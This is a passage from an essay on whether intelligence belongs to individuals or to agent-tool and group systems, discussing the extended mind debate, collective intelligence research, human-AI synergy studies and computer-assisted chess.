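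The street grid shows how much help people get without noticing, but it is less clear that the grid is part of what is intelligent. When Barack and Jaegle first test Otto, they say that he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan, which treats Manhattan as the circumstances in which he shows what he can do. An opponent can accept this and still deny that the grid is part of Otto's intelligence, since a fragile glass also needs something hard to land on before it will break, and the floor isn't part of what is fragile.

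The battery example has the same problem. The light also needs a bulb, but Barack and Jaegle treat the bulb as the trigger and the wire as part of the system. Someone could equally say that a battery is disposed to light a bulb when a wire and a socket connect the two, and then the battery alone would pass the test. The test can show that a system is too small only after someone has decided what is part of the system and what is part of the circumstances.

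### The plant and the carbon dioxide

Barack and Jaegle raise a version of this objection themselves and call the problem profound. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. In the same way, Notto might need his notebook to navigate, although the disposition to navigate belongs to him alone.

They accept that the autofink test can't settle this. If we add things until the system succeeds, and then look for the smallest system that does, we learn everything the task requires, but not which of those things are part of the intelligent system and which merely have to be there.

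They therefore add a second condition, the specificity condition. For a particular agent and type of task, something counts as part of the intelligent system if it belongs to the smallest system that passes the autofink test and it isn't present across different types of task. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but he can't play tennis or do sums without it either, so oxygen doesn't count. His notebook does count, because he could presumably play tennis without it.

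But Otto is also present in all these tasks, so the specificity condition would exclude him as well. Barack and Jaegle reply that the question was which parts of the context to add to an agent, and that nobody can ask it without assuming an agent, which they say they do "for better or worse". They define an agent, at a minimum, as a rule that turns situations and rewards into actions, together with whatever carries out the rule.

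This reply is reasonable, but it gives the agent a special status that nothing else in the system has. The notebook has to qualify as part of the system, while Otto doesn't. A critic could say we should expect this if Otto is the intelligent one and the notebook is an aid. The minimal definition of an agent doesn't help much, because Notto's rule for action might include looking things up, in which case the notebook could be part of the agent rather than its context. In a footnote, Barack and Jaegle say they wouldn't mind if someone identified the agent with the agent-in-context. Clark and Chalmers come close to this when they describe Otto as a combination of a body and outside resources.

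The specificity condition also seems to give an odd result for plants, if it applies to them at all. Barack and Jaegle illustrate it with Otto's oxygen and don't return to the plant. A plant can turn towards the light or take up water for a while without carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide is fairly specific to the task of producing oxygen. The condition would therefore make it part of the system that produces oxygen, which is the supposedly absurd conclusion that the objection relies on.

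The condition also favours tools with a single use. A tide table passes easily because it helps with only one type of task. Language helps with nearly everything people do, so it looks more like air, yet Barack and Jaegle say an agent's context can include it. They could reply that a thing drops out only if every task requires it, and some tasks don't require language. But general usefulness still counts against a tool. For Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, a notebook that Otto uses for everything is more clearly part of his mind than one he uses once.

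Barack and Jaegle don't claim that meeting the two conditions is either necessary or sufficient for being part of the intelligent system. They say only that the conditions deal with a range of central cases, and that other conditions may be useful. This is reasonable for a difficult boundary, but it weakens the conclusion. The autofink test was supposed to show that intelligence belongs to an agent-in-context and not to the agent alone. If the test can't separate parts of the intelligent system from surroundings the system needs, it shows only that agents need contexts, which people who think intelligence is inside the individual don't deny.

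### Fred and George

Barack and Jaegle draw three consequences from their view. The first is that intelligence is bound to a context. They suggest that scientists long underestimated animals because they tested them in settings very unlike the ones the animals had adapted to. This concern also applies to Thorndike's cats, whose escape times show how cats cope with wooden boxes and unfamiliar latches.

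They also think intelligence is specific to particular tasks. Doing a maths exam with a calculator takes different skills from doing it without one, so they treat these as different tasks. They say that g measures a disposition to do well on tests in classroom-like settings, and that there is no such thing as a disposition to perform tasks in general. Averaging over many tests doesn't measure a general disposition either, because getting a high average on those tests is another specific task. For the same reason, they say that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense.

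The last consequence is that nobody can compare the intelligence of different agents unless they first choose a context and a measure. Barack and Jaegle illustrate this with Fred and George. Fred is a master toolmaker of the Stone Age. After a long apprenticeship and years of experiment, he has invented new ways to make the sharpest and most reliable stone axes of his time. George lives in an automated city in the year 3000. At work, he pushes a few buttons to control machines that make tool parts at great speed. If he stops paying attention, the machines become less efficient but keep going.

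Most people would probably say that Fred is more intelligent. But George makes much better tools with much less effort, and he would easily beat Fred on a modern intelligence test because he spent six months preparing for one at school. A test of the skills needed in Fred's world would favour Fred. Barack and Jaegle doubt that Fred would rise to run the company if both had grown up in George's world, which might seem a fairer comparison. Fred succeeded partly because he came from a family whose members could become apprentices, had very good control of his hands, and was willing to obey a master for many years. These advantages might help him little in the year 3000.

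Barack and Jaegle are right that we can't simply infer how Fred would do in one world from his success in another. But George is an awkward example for their view. The machines keep making tool parts without him, so the smallest system that can make the parts doesn't include him. He is part of the system only because Barack and Jaegle presuppose an agent, and he is the obvious person to choose. They are in effect comparing a craftsman with a factory. Our reluctance to credit George with the factory's output may show that we are looking for his contribution.

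### What would be lost without comparison

The claim that intelligence can't be compared has to allow for ordinary statements such as "Notto finds his way better than Otto". Barack and Jaegle accept these statements as long as there is a measure, such as how often each man reaches his destination. Another objection is that if every change of context produces a new bearer of intelligence, then a man with a notebook in the morning and the same man with the same notebook in the evening are different bearers, and we can't compare even those two.

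Barack and Jaegle answer by comparing the agent-in-context to a straight line, y = mx + b. Changing x moves us along the same line, but changing m or b gives a different line. Likewise, they say, some changes in the surroundings leave the agent-in-context the same and others produce a new one, but they don't say which. A change in the time of day is easy to classify, but a new notebook or an unfamiliar examiner is hard. They also don't explain why a calculator turns an exam into a different task, while a notebook leaves Notto with the same task as Otto.

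Some invented figures show when comparison fails. Suppose Fred, his apprentice and George each try to make tools in a Stone Age workshop and then in an automated factory, and these are their rates of success:

| | Workshop | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Fred | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Apprentice | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| George | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Whether Fred does better than George overall depends on how much weight each place gets. With equal weights, Fred averages 0.65 and George 0.45. With 90% of the weight on the factory, Fred averages 0.45 and George 0.73. No fact about the two men makes one set of weights correct, and Barack and Jaegle are right to object when someone presents a choice of weights as a neutral measure. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same problem because it gives simple environments more weight. But comparing people across contexts is a problem only when their order changes from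 one context to another. Fred beats his apprentice in both places, so he comes out ahead whatever the weights are.

We need research to find out how often the order changes, because the nature of dispositions doesn't settle it. The positive correlations behind g suggest that, among people who take the same kinds of test, the order changes less often than it would if scores on different tests were unrelated. Barack and Jaegle allow that a test score may predict performance elsewhere, although they think IQ tests predict little outside academic settings. If they are right, that counts against using IQ scores widely, but it doesn't show that comparison is meaningless.

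If comparison were impossible, Binet's test could not have found children who needed extra help, because it worked by comparing a child with others of the same age. Nobody could say whether an AI system was more intelligent than the one it replaced. Supporters of extended intelligence would have a problem too, because Engelbart's plan for improving people's tools requires comparing the same people before and after. Barack and Jaegle's own argument relies on comparisons. It starts from the observation that the same agent does better in some contexts than in others, and that different agents perform differently in the same context.

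## The case that intelligence stays in the individual

Barack and Jaegle have to assume an agent before they can ask which tools belong to it. Supporters of the embedded view, whom the philosopher Wilson (2013) calls individualists, think this agent does all the thinking, however much outside things influence it.

### What notebooks lack

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of thinking depends on its own nature. We therefore need to know what kind of process thinking is to find out whether writing on paper is part of it.

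Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on a social convention. A written 3 means three only because people agreed to use it that way, but they argue that a thought about three needs no such agreement. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can pick out the flag, but it can't assign a meaning to a particular pattern of firing neurons because nobody can pick out the pattern. This is fairly good evidence that thoughts don't get their meaning by convention, but it doesn't explain how they get it. Adams and Aizawa rely on other philosophers for that, and admit that psychology has no well-established account of what makes a process cognitive.

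Adams and Aizawa also argue that thinking follows regularities that psychologists have found in people and not in tools. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, whereas a notebook preserves every line equally well. They don't think processing information is enough to make tools like brains, because DVD players and radios do that too. Their list of such devices included phones and personal computers, and part of their evidence was that these couldn't handle language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Phones and computers can now do both, so that evidence no longer holds. Two systems can still do the same job in different ways, but anyone defending the claim today has to show how the processes differ.

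Clark suggests that brains and notebooks may still have something important in common. Scientists have found the same mathematical pattern in the sizes of cities and the frequency of avalanches in sandpiles, so they might also find a pattern that brains and notebooks share. Adams and Aizawa reply, reasonably, that the possibility of such a pattern isn't evidence that one exists.

### Clark's answer about parts

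Clark's main reply reworks the joke about the pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4. He asks why a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral in front of it, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron thinks, but neurons are parts of the monkey's mind. Clark says that he and Chalmers likewise asked when an object becomes part of a larger system that thinks, and never claimed that a notebook thinks. He adds that connection matters even for neurons, because it determines whose mind a neuron belongs to.

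Clark answers the point about convention by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, so they can read them later. The words in these pictures have their meaning by convention, like the words in Otto's notebook. Clark thinks we would count the store as part of a Martian's mind even when the Martian wasn't reading from it, and that only prejudice in favour of skin and skull stops us from treating Otto's notebook the same way.

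Aizawa, an individualist, argues in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012) that even the simplest form of the fallacy is more common than defenders of the extended mind realise. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, another individualist reply, argues that it isn't radical to say a mind could extend outside the head. Many philosophers already accept this because they think minds could be made of many different materials.

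Their best answer is to distinguish an extended cognitive system from extended cognition. Shapiro (2009) gives this distinction special attention in his review of Adams and Aizawa's book, *The Bounds of Cognition*. Otto and his notebook could form a single system, like the gardener and her shears, even though no thinking happens in the notebook. The distinction still wouldn't show that intelligence belongs to Otto alone.

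### What a person carries from task to task

The Martians' store of pictures seems to be part of their minds largely because they carry it everywhere and can use it together with their other abilities. Ideas like these are central to the philosopher Robert Rupert's case for the embedded view.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, first argues that the embedded view can explain Otto's behavior without redefining psychological terms. On this view, Otto looks at his notebook, forms a belief about the address and walks there. Psychologists already need perception, belief and action to explain how anyone follows a road sign. The extended view explains the same walk, but requires redefining belief and memory to include ink on paper. Rupert thinks this is worth doing only if it explains something more, and he argues that it doesn't.

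Clark and Chalmers also appealed to simplicity. They thought that mentioning the notebook every time they explained Otto's actions was needlessly complicated. Their explanation may be simpler for Otto, but Rupert's is simpler for psychology as a whole, which has to cover people with and without notebooks.

Rupert supports his view with experiments on memory. People learning pairs of words remember them better if they make up their own sentence to link each pair than if someone gives them one. They also find a new pair harder to learn if they have already learned to match one of its words with something else. A notebook needn't show either effect. Otto can read an entry equally well whoever composed it, and an old address doesn't make a new one harder to write down. His notebook and Inga's memory both store information and guide action, but a category broad enough to include both leaves out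 much of what psychologists have discovered about memory.

Rupert also considers how psychologists study development. A child learning to count may use fingers one day and beads the next. If every combination of child and tool were a separate thinker, none would last long enough to learn much. The child persists, and what the child has learned explains why the later combinations count better.

In a 2009 book, Rupert defines a cognitive system as a lasting, integrated set of capacities that contribute in different combinations to many kinds of mental work. The memory people use in arithmetic is a plausible example of such a capacity. Han and colleagues found that people who were better at keeping track of moving dots were also better at mental multiplication, as we would expect if the same capacity helped with both. A pencil helps with multiplication but not with tracking dots. The fact that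 g predicts success in both school and work also fits Rupert's view but doesn't prove it.

Rupert's test is almost the reverse of Barack and Jaegle's, under which a tool is part of the intelligent system only if it isn't present across different types of task. Rupert's is closer to the ordinary idea of intelligence as something a person can apply to many problems.

Tools that people carry everywhere are the hardest cases for him. Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, report that Chalmers thinks his iPhone meets the conditions he and Clark set out in 1998, and that Clark agrees. A phone can help its owner navigate, do arithmetic, spell and remember birthdays. A part of the brain specialised for recognising faces may well contribute to fewer kinds of task.

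Rupert could answer that these functions are separate and that the owner has to combine them. A phone's calculator doesn't use what's in the calendar, whereas a person's memory of last week can affect almost anything they think about. This answer was stronger when phones only ran separate programs. An assistant that can use its owner's messages, calendar and location together is more integrated, so future phones might pass Rupert's test even if their owners stayed the same.

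Wilson and Clark, in *How to Situate Cognition*, doubt that a cognitive system has to last. They think a person and a tool can form a "transient extended cognitive system" for a single job. But Clark also assumes, in a passage quoted in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, that the brain is, for now, "the essential core element in all episodes of individual human cognitive activity". An individualist could reasonably ask why this core isn't the thinker. Clark can answer that an element shared by many systems needn't be the whole of any of them, just as a violinist who belongs to three quartets doesn't perform any of their pieces alone.

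### Where the mind would stop

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it is hard to exclude a phone, then the internet, and then perhaps the engineers who keep the internet running. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* lists it among the main objections to the extended mind, along with Adams and Aizawa's objections and the claim that the embedded view is better.

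Rupert challenges Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information in his notebook in the past. If they keep this condition, the notebook contains beliefs only because of something that once happened in Otto's head, so the head again seems to be what matters. If they drop it, anyone who can phone directory enquiries already has a belief about the phone number of every listed person they can name.

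Even if the internet counts as part of a person's mind, it is easier to deny that its engineers do. They keep the servers running, much as the heart keeps the brain supplied with blood, and neither job is part of the thinking. A friend who answers questions by phone is a harder case, because the friend supplies the information. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a waiter could store someone's beliefs about food, so they can't exclude the friend merely for being another person.

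Wikforss accepts that a belief could in principle be outside the head, but only if the information there does what beliefs do in everyday explanations of behaviour. She thinks this is much more demanding than Clark and Chalmers's four conditions. If Inga hears that 53rd Street is closed, she'll realise at once that the museum may be hard to reach. Someone who could find the museum's address online but has never looked it up won't. This is a good reason to deny that people believe everything they could find online. But Otto wouldn't make the connection either until he opened his notebook, so a strict version of the rule might also exclude the information in it.

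In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Adams who writes with Aizawa) and Chauncey Maher argue for another rule, that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its use of meaningful symbols. The navigation team that Hutchins studied might qualify, because its members compared three lines on the chart to check their measurements. A person with a search engine probably wouldn't, because only the person would care whether the answer was true.

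None of these rules has ended the dispute. The skin is a much clearer boundary, but it isn't obviously the right one. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Tetris implant inside the skin that does the same job as a button outside it. An individualist who wants to treat the two differently needs a better reason than location, and Rupert's idea of an integrated set of capacities may be the best available.

### Norman's checklist

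The psychologist Donald Norman described the effect of a tool without first deciding where the mind stops. In his 1991 chapter *Cognitive Artifacts*, he considers a checklist from two points of view. The system view is that of an outside observer, who sees that the person and the list together forget less than the person would alone, so the list seems to have improved the system's memory. In the personal view, which is that of the person using the list, their memory is the same but their task has changed. Instead of remembering every item, they have to write the list, remember to look at it, and read and understand it. Someone else may even have written the list long before.

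Hutchins took a similar view of the navigators' tools and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, of shopping lists. So people who believe in distributed cognition can also accept the personal view.

Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, uses a game to show how much easier the new task can be. Two players take turns to choose a digit from 1 to 9, without repeating any, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3 and is about to choose. It takes some arithmetic to see that the second player must take 6, because 4 + 5 + 6 is 15. It is much easier with the digits in a square:

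| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three digits does. The game is therefore the same as noughts and crosses, and the second player only has to notice that the opponent has two squares on a diagonal and take the third. Norman adds that the sums would be easier than the lines for a computer, so the difficulty of a task also depends on what is doing it.

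Someone who would probably fail to multiply 4,738 by 6,254 in their head usually gets the right answer with paper. On the system view, the person and the paper form a system that does the multiplication. On the personal view, the person only multiplies single digits and adds up columns, and never multiplies two four-digit numbers. They also have to keep the columns straight, which wasn't a problem in their head. With a calculator, their task is to copy eight digits and press two other keys.

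Even with the same pencil and paper, the same person can find a calculation easy or hard depending on the notation. Norman points out that 306 × 238 is very difficult to work out in Roman numerals, as CCCVI × CCXXXVIII. But adding the two numbers is easier in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones, because people can put all the letters together, sort them, and replace groups such as VV with X, without knowing that 6 and 8 make 14.

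Norman is not an individualist, since he thinks the power of the unaided mind is "highly overrated" and that "it is things that make us smart". But individualists can use the personal view he describes to state their position precisely: paper gives people an easier task but doesn't make them more intelligent. The personal view doesn't prove them right, because the system view describes the same person using paper equally accurately.

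### Thinking and performance

Anyone who defines intelligence as performance can set aside much of this dispute. Adams and Aizawa's marks of the cognitive, such as whether a system's symbols have non-derived content or whether it remembers lists the way people do, are relevant to whether the system thinks but not to whether it performs well.

Their warning about connection still has some use. They note that someone could carry a rock everywhere, use it often and trust it completely, and it still wouldn't be part of that person's memory. If intelligence is performance, we can rule out the rock as an aid to memory by taking it away and checking that the person remembers just as much. This test doesn't rule out Otto's notebook, because he would remember less without it.

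One of Rupert's points is mainly about how psychologists should classify beliefs and memories, so it has little to do with performance. His point about what people carry from task to task is more relevant. Legg and Hutter's definition requires the same agent to act in many environments, so a tide table, which is rarely useful, would add little to a person's score. But that requirement favours anything lasting and widely useful, whether or not it is biological, so a phone that its owner always had could add a good deal.

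If performance included whatever people could do with any aid within reach, most people with internet access would do about equally well on a test of facts, and their scores would mostly measure the internet. An examiner can avoid this problem by listing the permitted aids, without deciding where the mind ends.

Norman's two views are about performance from the start, so they apply whichever definition we use.

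### What both sides could accept

Most of this is easier to discuss if we distinguish "unaided ability" from "equipped performance". Both sides could then agree that picking up a pencil greatly improves a person's equipped performance without changing their unaided ability. Adams and Aizawa could credit the improvement to the person and the pencil together, while denying that the pencil thinks. Clark and Chalmers could accept that unaided ability is worth studying, since they already say this about the "Naked Mind".

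Barack and Jaegle might object that nobody is ever unaided, because even a person taking a test has a quiet room and a familiar language. They could accept the term "unaided" if it meant performance in that context. Individualists could accept "equipped performance" because it doesn't imply that the equipment is intelligent.

Both sides could also agree that tools may change unaided ability over time. Someone who writes out hundreds of multiplications will probably get better at remembering single-digit products, and someone who always uses a calculator may forget them. Measuring ability with and without tools separately would show whether this had happened, while a single score for "intelligence" might not.

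The two sides would still disagree about whether any thinking happens on the paper, and about which of the two quantities deserves to be called intelligence. But neither could then treat a result about one quantity as a result about the other. For example, someone who can't multiply in their head may still do it well with a sheet of paper, and a right answer from a calculator doesn't show that the person using it can multiply.

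## Whether individual ability predicts what groups and equipped people achieve

If intelligence belongs to individuals, people's unaided ability should largely predict what they achieve in groups and with tools. The benefit of a tool should end when people lose access to it, unless they have learned something from using it. If groups and human-tool systems are intelligent in their own right, some should reliably do better than others in ways that their members' individual scores don't predict.

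These predictions are weaker tests of the two views than they seem. If everyone in an arithmetic exam has a calculator, skill at mental arithmetic will stop predicting the marks, but this doesn't show that anyone's intelligence has moved into the calculator, so a weak correlation doesn't refute individualists. Nor is it evidence against Barack and Jaegle if a tool's benefit ends when the tool is taken away. They would expect this too, since they think that Notto without his notebook would navigate only as well as Otto.

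### A general factor for groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a group version of g, the general factor in individuals' test scores. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together.

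Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance, which is typical of individual intelligence tests. As with g, that figure overstates how much the tasks have in common, because with five tasks it would be 20% even if the scores were unrelated. When Woolley and colleagues counted only the variance the tasks shared, they got 31%. They called the factor c, for collective intelligence.

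Each group then played draughts against a computer. The groups' c scores correlated with their results at 0.52, and their members' average intelligence correlated with those results at 0.18. In a second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the last task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated with success at 0.33. Among the groups, members' average intelligence correlated with success at 0.18, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

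Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the highest scorer's. It correlated more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.

Woolley and colleagues conclude that c is a property of the group itself. This supports the view that groups can be intelligent, because psychologists attribute general intelligence to people on much the same kind of evidence. An individualist can reply that social sensitivity and letting others speak are also traits of individuals, although IQ tests don't measure them. This reply is more convincing for sensitivity than for turn-taking, which depends on who else is in the group.

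Members' ability can also be expected to predict less in groups because group averages vary less than individual scores. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, is 15 for individual IQs but only about 8.7 for the averages of randomly formed groups of three, because high and low scorers partly cancel out. If ability mattered as much to groups as it did to the people who did the design problem alone, and everything else that affected the scores varied as much as before, the correlation would still fall from 0.33 to about 0.20, close to the 0.18 that Woolley and colleagues found. So the fall may show only that randomly formed groups don't differ much in ability.

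### The dispute over c

In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. The correlation of 0.15 in the 2010 paper corresponds to about 2%. Bates and Gupta also found no advantage for groups that shared the talking more equally or included more women.

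Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) questioned whether c exists. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, they reanalysed data from six studies and found that c explained little of the variation in group performance and scores on the tasks meant to measure it didn't agree well with one another. The same paper reports that Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a follow-up to the 2010 work, found that the eye test predicted collective intelligence equally well online and face to face.

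The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Christoph Riedl and colleagues, 2021), supports c. It pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and more than 5,000 people, and found a general factor. The way members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone also worked on this analysis, so it isn't an independent check.

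Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), who are more independent, combined eight samples covering 857 groups in *g versus c*. They found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a further task, which is about 7% of the variance. The plausible range for the correlation is wide, from 0.10 to 0.40, and most of the studies hadn't accounted for members' own intelligence. In a second analysis, they found a correlation of only 0.06 between members' IQ and group performance, but *High-performing teams* points out that this figure comes from just five samples and is unlikely to be reliable.

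The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. *High-performing teams* describes another review, which found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and sums. Planning and creative work seemed to involve several separate abilities. A group that is good at puzzles may therefore be no better than others at settling an argument.

Some groups are probably better than others in general at certain kinds of task, but nobody has established how much of this comes from having able members. If Bates and Gupta are right, individualists can explain most of c without assuming a group mind. But that wouldn't show that groups can't be intelligent. Intelligence could still belong to the group, just as a group can overload a lift even though its total weight is completely determined by the weights of its members.

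### Skill alone and skill with an AI

In a group, every member might contribute intelligence, so it is easier to compare individual and joint performance when one person works with an AI model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised their performance by 29 percentage points, while access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23.

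Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. A statistical model that separated the two abilities predicted people's answers clearly better than a model with only one. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted success with AI but not alone. People with high ability still did best overall, but those with lower ability gained the most from working with AI.

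So people's unaided ability only partly predicts how well they perform with tools. This doesn't show that intelligence lies outside the person, because skill at using AI could be another ability that individuals have.

Riedl goes further in a later paper with Rosas, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). They propose that a system has emergent abilities only if it has synergistic information about the results that matter, meaning information available only from its parts jointly. For example, if two people each toss a coin in secret, neither coin alone gives any clue to whether the two match, but both coins together settle it. Riedl and Rosas use a mathematical account of how information can be divided among a system's parts, and they contrast synergistic information with information that only one part has and information that both parts have.

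They then use the data on the 667 people to try to rule out the alternatives. If people were only copying the AI's answers, they should not have improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, but they did. If people and AI were mostly contributing the same knowledge, the gains should have been smallest on questions people found hard. But people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 17 to 19% of the easiest questions and 31 to 38% of the hardest.

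This is decent evidence that a person and a model achieve something together that neither achieves alone, but users could still have copied some answers, because a model that fails when simply given the question may succeed after a hint. Riedl and Rosas also say that AI gave no benefit to someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero. Their estimate was about zero, but its uncertainty range included a substantial benefit.

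A more basic difficulty is that Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy even if the AI only prompts people to produce knowledge they already had. An individualist would say the knowledge was in the person all along, as when a photograph brings back a forgotten holiday. The mathematics shows that the result depended on both the person and the prompt, which is consistent with both Norman's system view and his personal view.

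### Whose skill is it?

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, found an even weaker link between ability and results with AI. Her participants forecast real events on Polymarket, a betting site. The error score was the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by 100. An 80% forecast for an event that happened scored 4, and a 50% forecast scored 25 whether or not the event happened.

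The 35 people without AI had an average error of 14.7, and the AI models on their own averaged 5.5. Among the people without AI, those with higher general ability made smaller errors, with a correlation of about −0.45. Among the 42 people with AI, that correlation was only −0.10, but those better at seeing things from another person's perspective still made smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32.

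Some of these averages hide large differences. Nine people who questioned the AI and built on its answers had an average error of 3.8. Another nine, who mainly used it to check a guess they had already made, averaged 31.7, which is worse than always saying 50%. Errors that large could easily hide a relationship between ability and accuracy. The nine best forecasters scored much higher on general ability than the other AI users, which suggests that ability still mattered. However, Ming classified people's styles afterwards and treated members of the same three-person team as separate cases. She calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

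*Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* reports five studies of whether some people are generally better at using AI. A common factor extracted from people's scores on various tasks with ChatGPT predicted how well the same people later did on new tasks with other systems, including Google's Gemini and a program that plays the board game renju. In various checks, IQ, social intelligence and knowledge of computers didn't explain the results.

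This result supports individualists more than it may seem to. If the skill belonged to a person together with one particular AI, we would expect it to disappear when the AI changed, but people seem to keep some of it. That fits Rupert's view that a mind is made up of what a person carries from task to task. Barack and Jaegle could answer that using ChatGPT and using Gemini are similar contexts, so the result is weak evidence for an ability that is independent of context.

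An AI's own ability isn't a reliable guide to what people achieve with it either. *ChatBench* (2025) found that the accuracy of AI models answering questions alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them. A supporter of the system view would expect this, because how the parts work together should matter as well as how good each part is. An individualist can explain it by differences in how well people use the same tool.

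### When the combination does worse than the AI

A person with an AI usually does better than a person without one, but may do worse than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older AI systems that did not generate text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

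Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone.

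AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict the result for any particular job. Comparing a combination with whichever of two others scored better is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the better score may be partly luck. Still, the pattern matches the one from 2024, and these problems probably don't explain all of it.

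A person whose checking improves one AI's answers can make a better AI's answers worse. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Someone checking its answers corrects 30% of the mistakes but also spoils 1% of the right answers. They fix 30 and spoil 9, for a gain of 21. A better AI gets only 10 wrong. At the same rates, the same person fixes 3 and spoils about 10, for a loss of 7. Unless they become better at telling when the AI is wrong, its answers will be more accurate without their changes.

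People may be able to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 paper and found tentative evidence of better results when participants were told whether they had been right. When people got this feedback and the AI explained its advice, the two together tended to outperform either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the job, much as de Prony's workers did, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

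These results partly fit Barack and Jaegle's view, since what people achieved depended heavily on the arrangement. But they also pose a problem for it, because if an AI does better alone than with a person, adding the person makes the system larger but not more intelligent, at least judged by success at the task.

### Chess with a computer partner

In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. A month later they played again, each with a computer to consult, and drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. A few games prove little, but his explanation is plausible, since both players had much the same help with the part of the game he did best.

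In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the computers and comparing what they produced.

A larger study suggests that this win wasn't just luck. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess, in "centaur" chess, where they could consult a computer throughout, and in tournaments where the computer played for them. The study covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. The abilities that helped people who played with computers were unrelated, or even negatively related, to those that helped them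 in ordinary chess. *AIQ*, which draws on 18 years of tournaments for people with computers, finds that some players did consistently better than their own chess ability and their computer's strength would predict.

Barack and Jaegle consider this among the best evidence that playing chess with a computer is a different task, performed by a different system. An individualist can reply that directing a computer is also an individual skill, and that chess ability was the wrong one to measure. Both explanations assume that the person contributes something.

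That contribution is harder to find once the computer rarely makes a mistake that a person could correct. In correspondence chess, players have days to choose a move and may use computers freely. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. The author won a North American event with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996, when consumer computers were still too weak to affect play much. He now worries that computers will make correspondence chess irrelevant.

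Better play generally produces more draws. The Spectator Australia contrasts an early 20-game match, in which 75% of the games had a winner, with Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, in which under 25% of the slow games did. Computers are now much stronger than any human player, and games between them have a winner even less often. Correspondence players who use computers freely therefore have very little room to gain an advantage.

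Draws are only indirect evidence of what the human partner contributes. Two people might draw because neither adds anything to the computer's moves, or because they add equally good ideas. A more direct test would be a long match between a computer alone and the same computer with a human partner. The figures in the checking example suggest that as the computer's mistakes become rarer, the person has less to correct, until the best they can do is accept every move. The smallest system that plays the chess then no longer includes the person, even if they still sit at the computer, just as the factory could make tool parts without George.

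### What remains when the tool is gone

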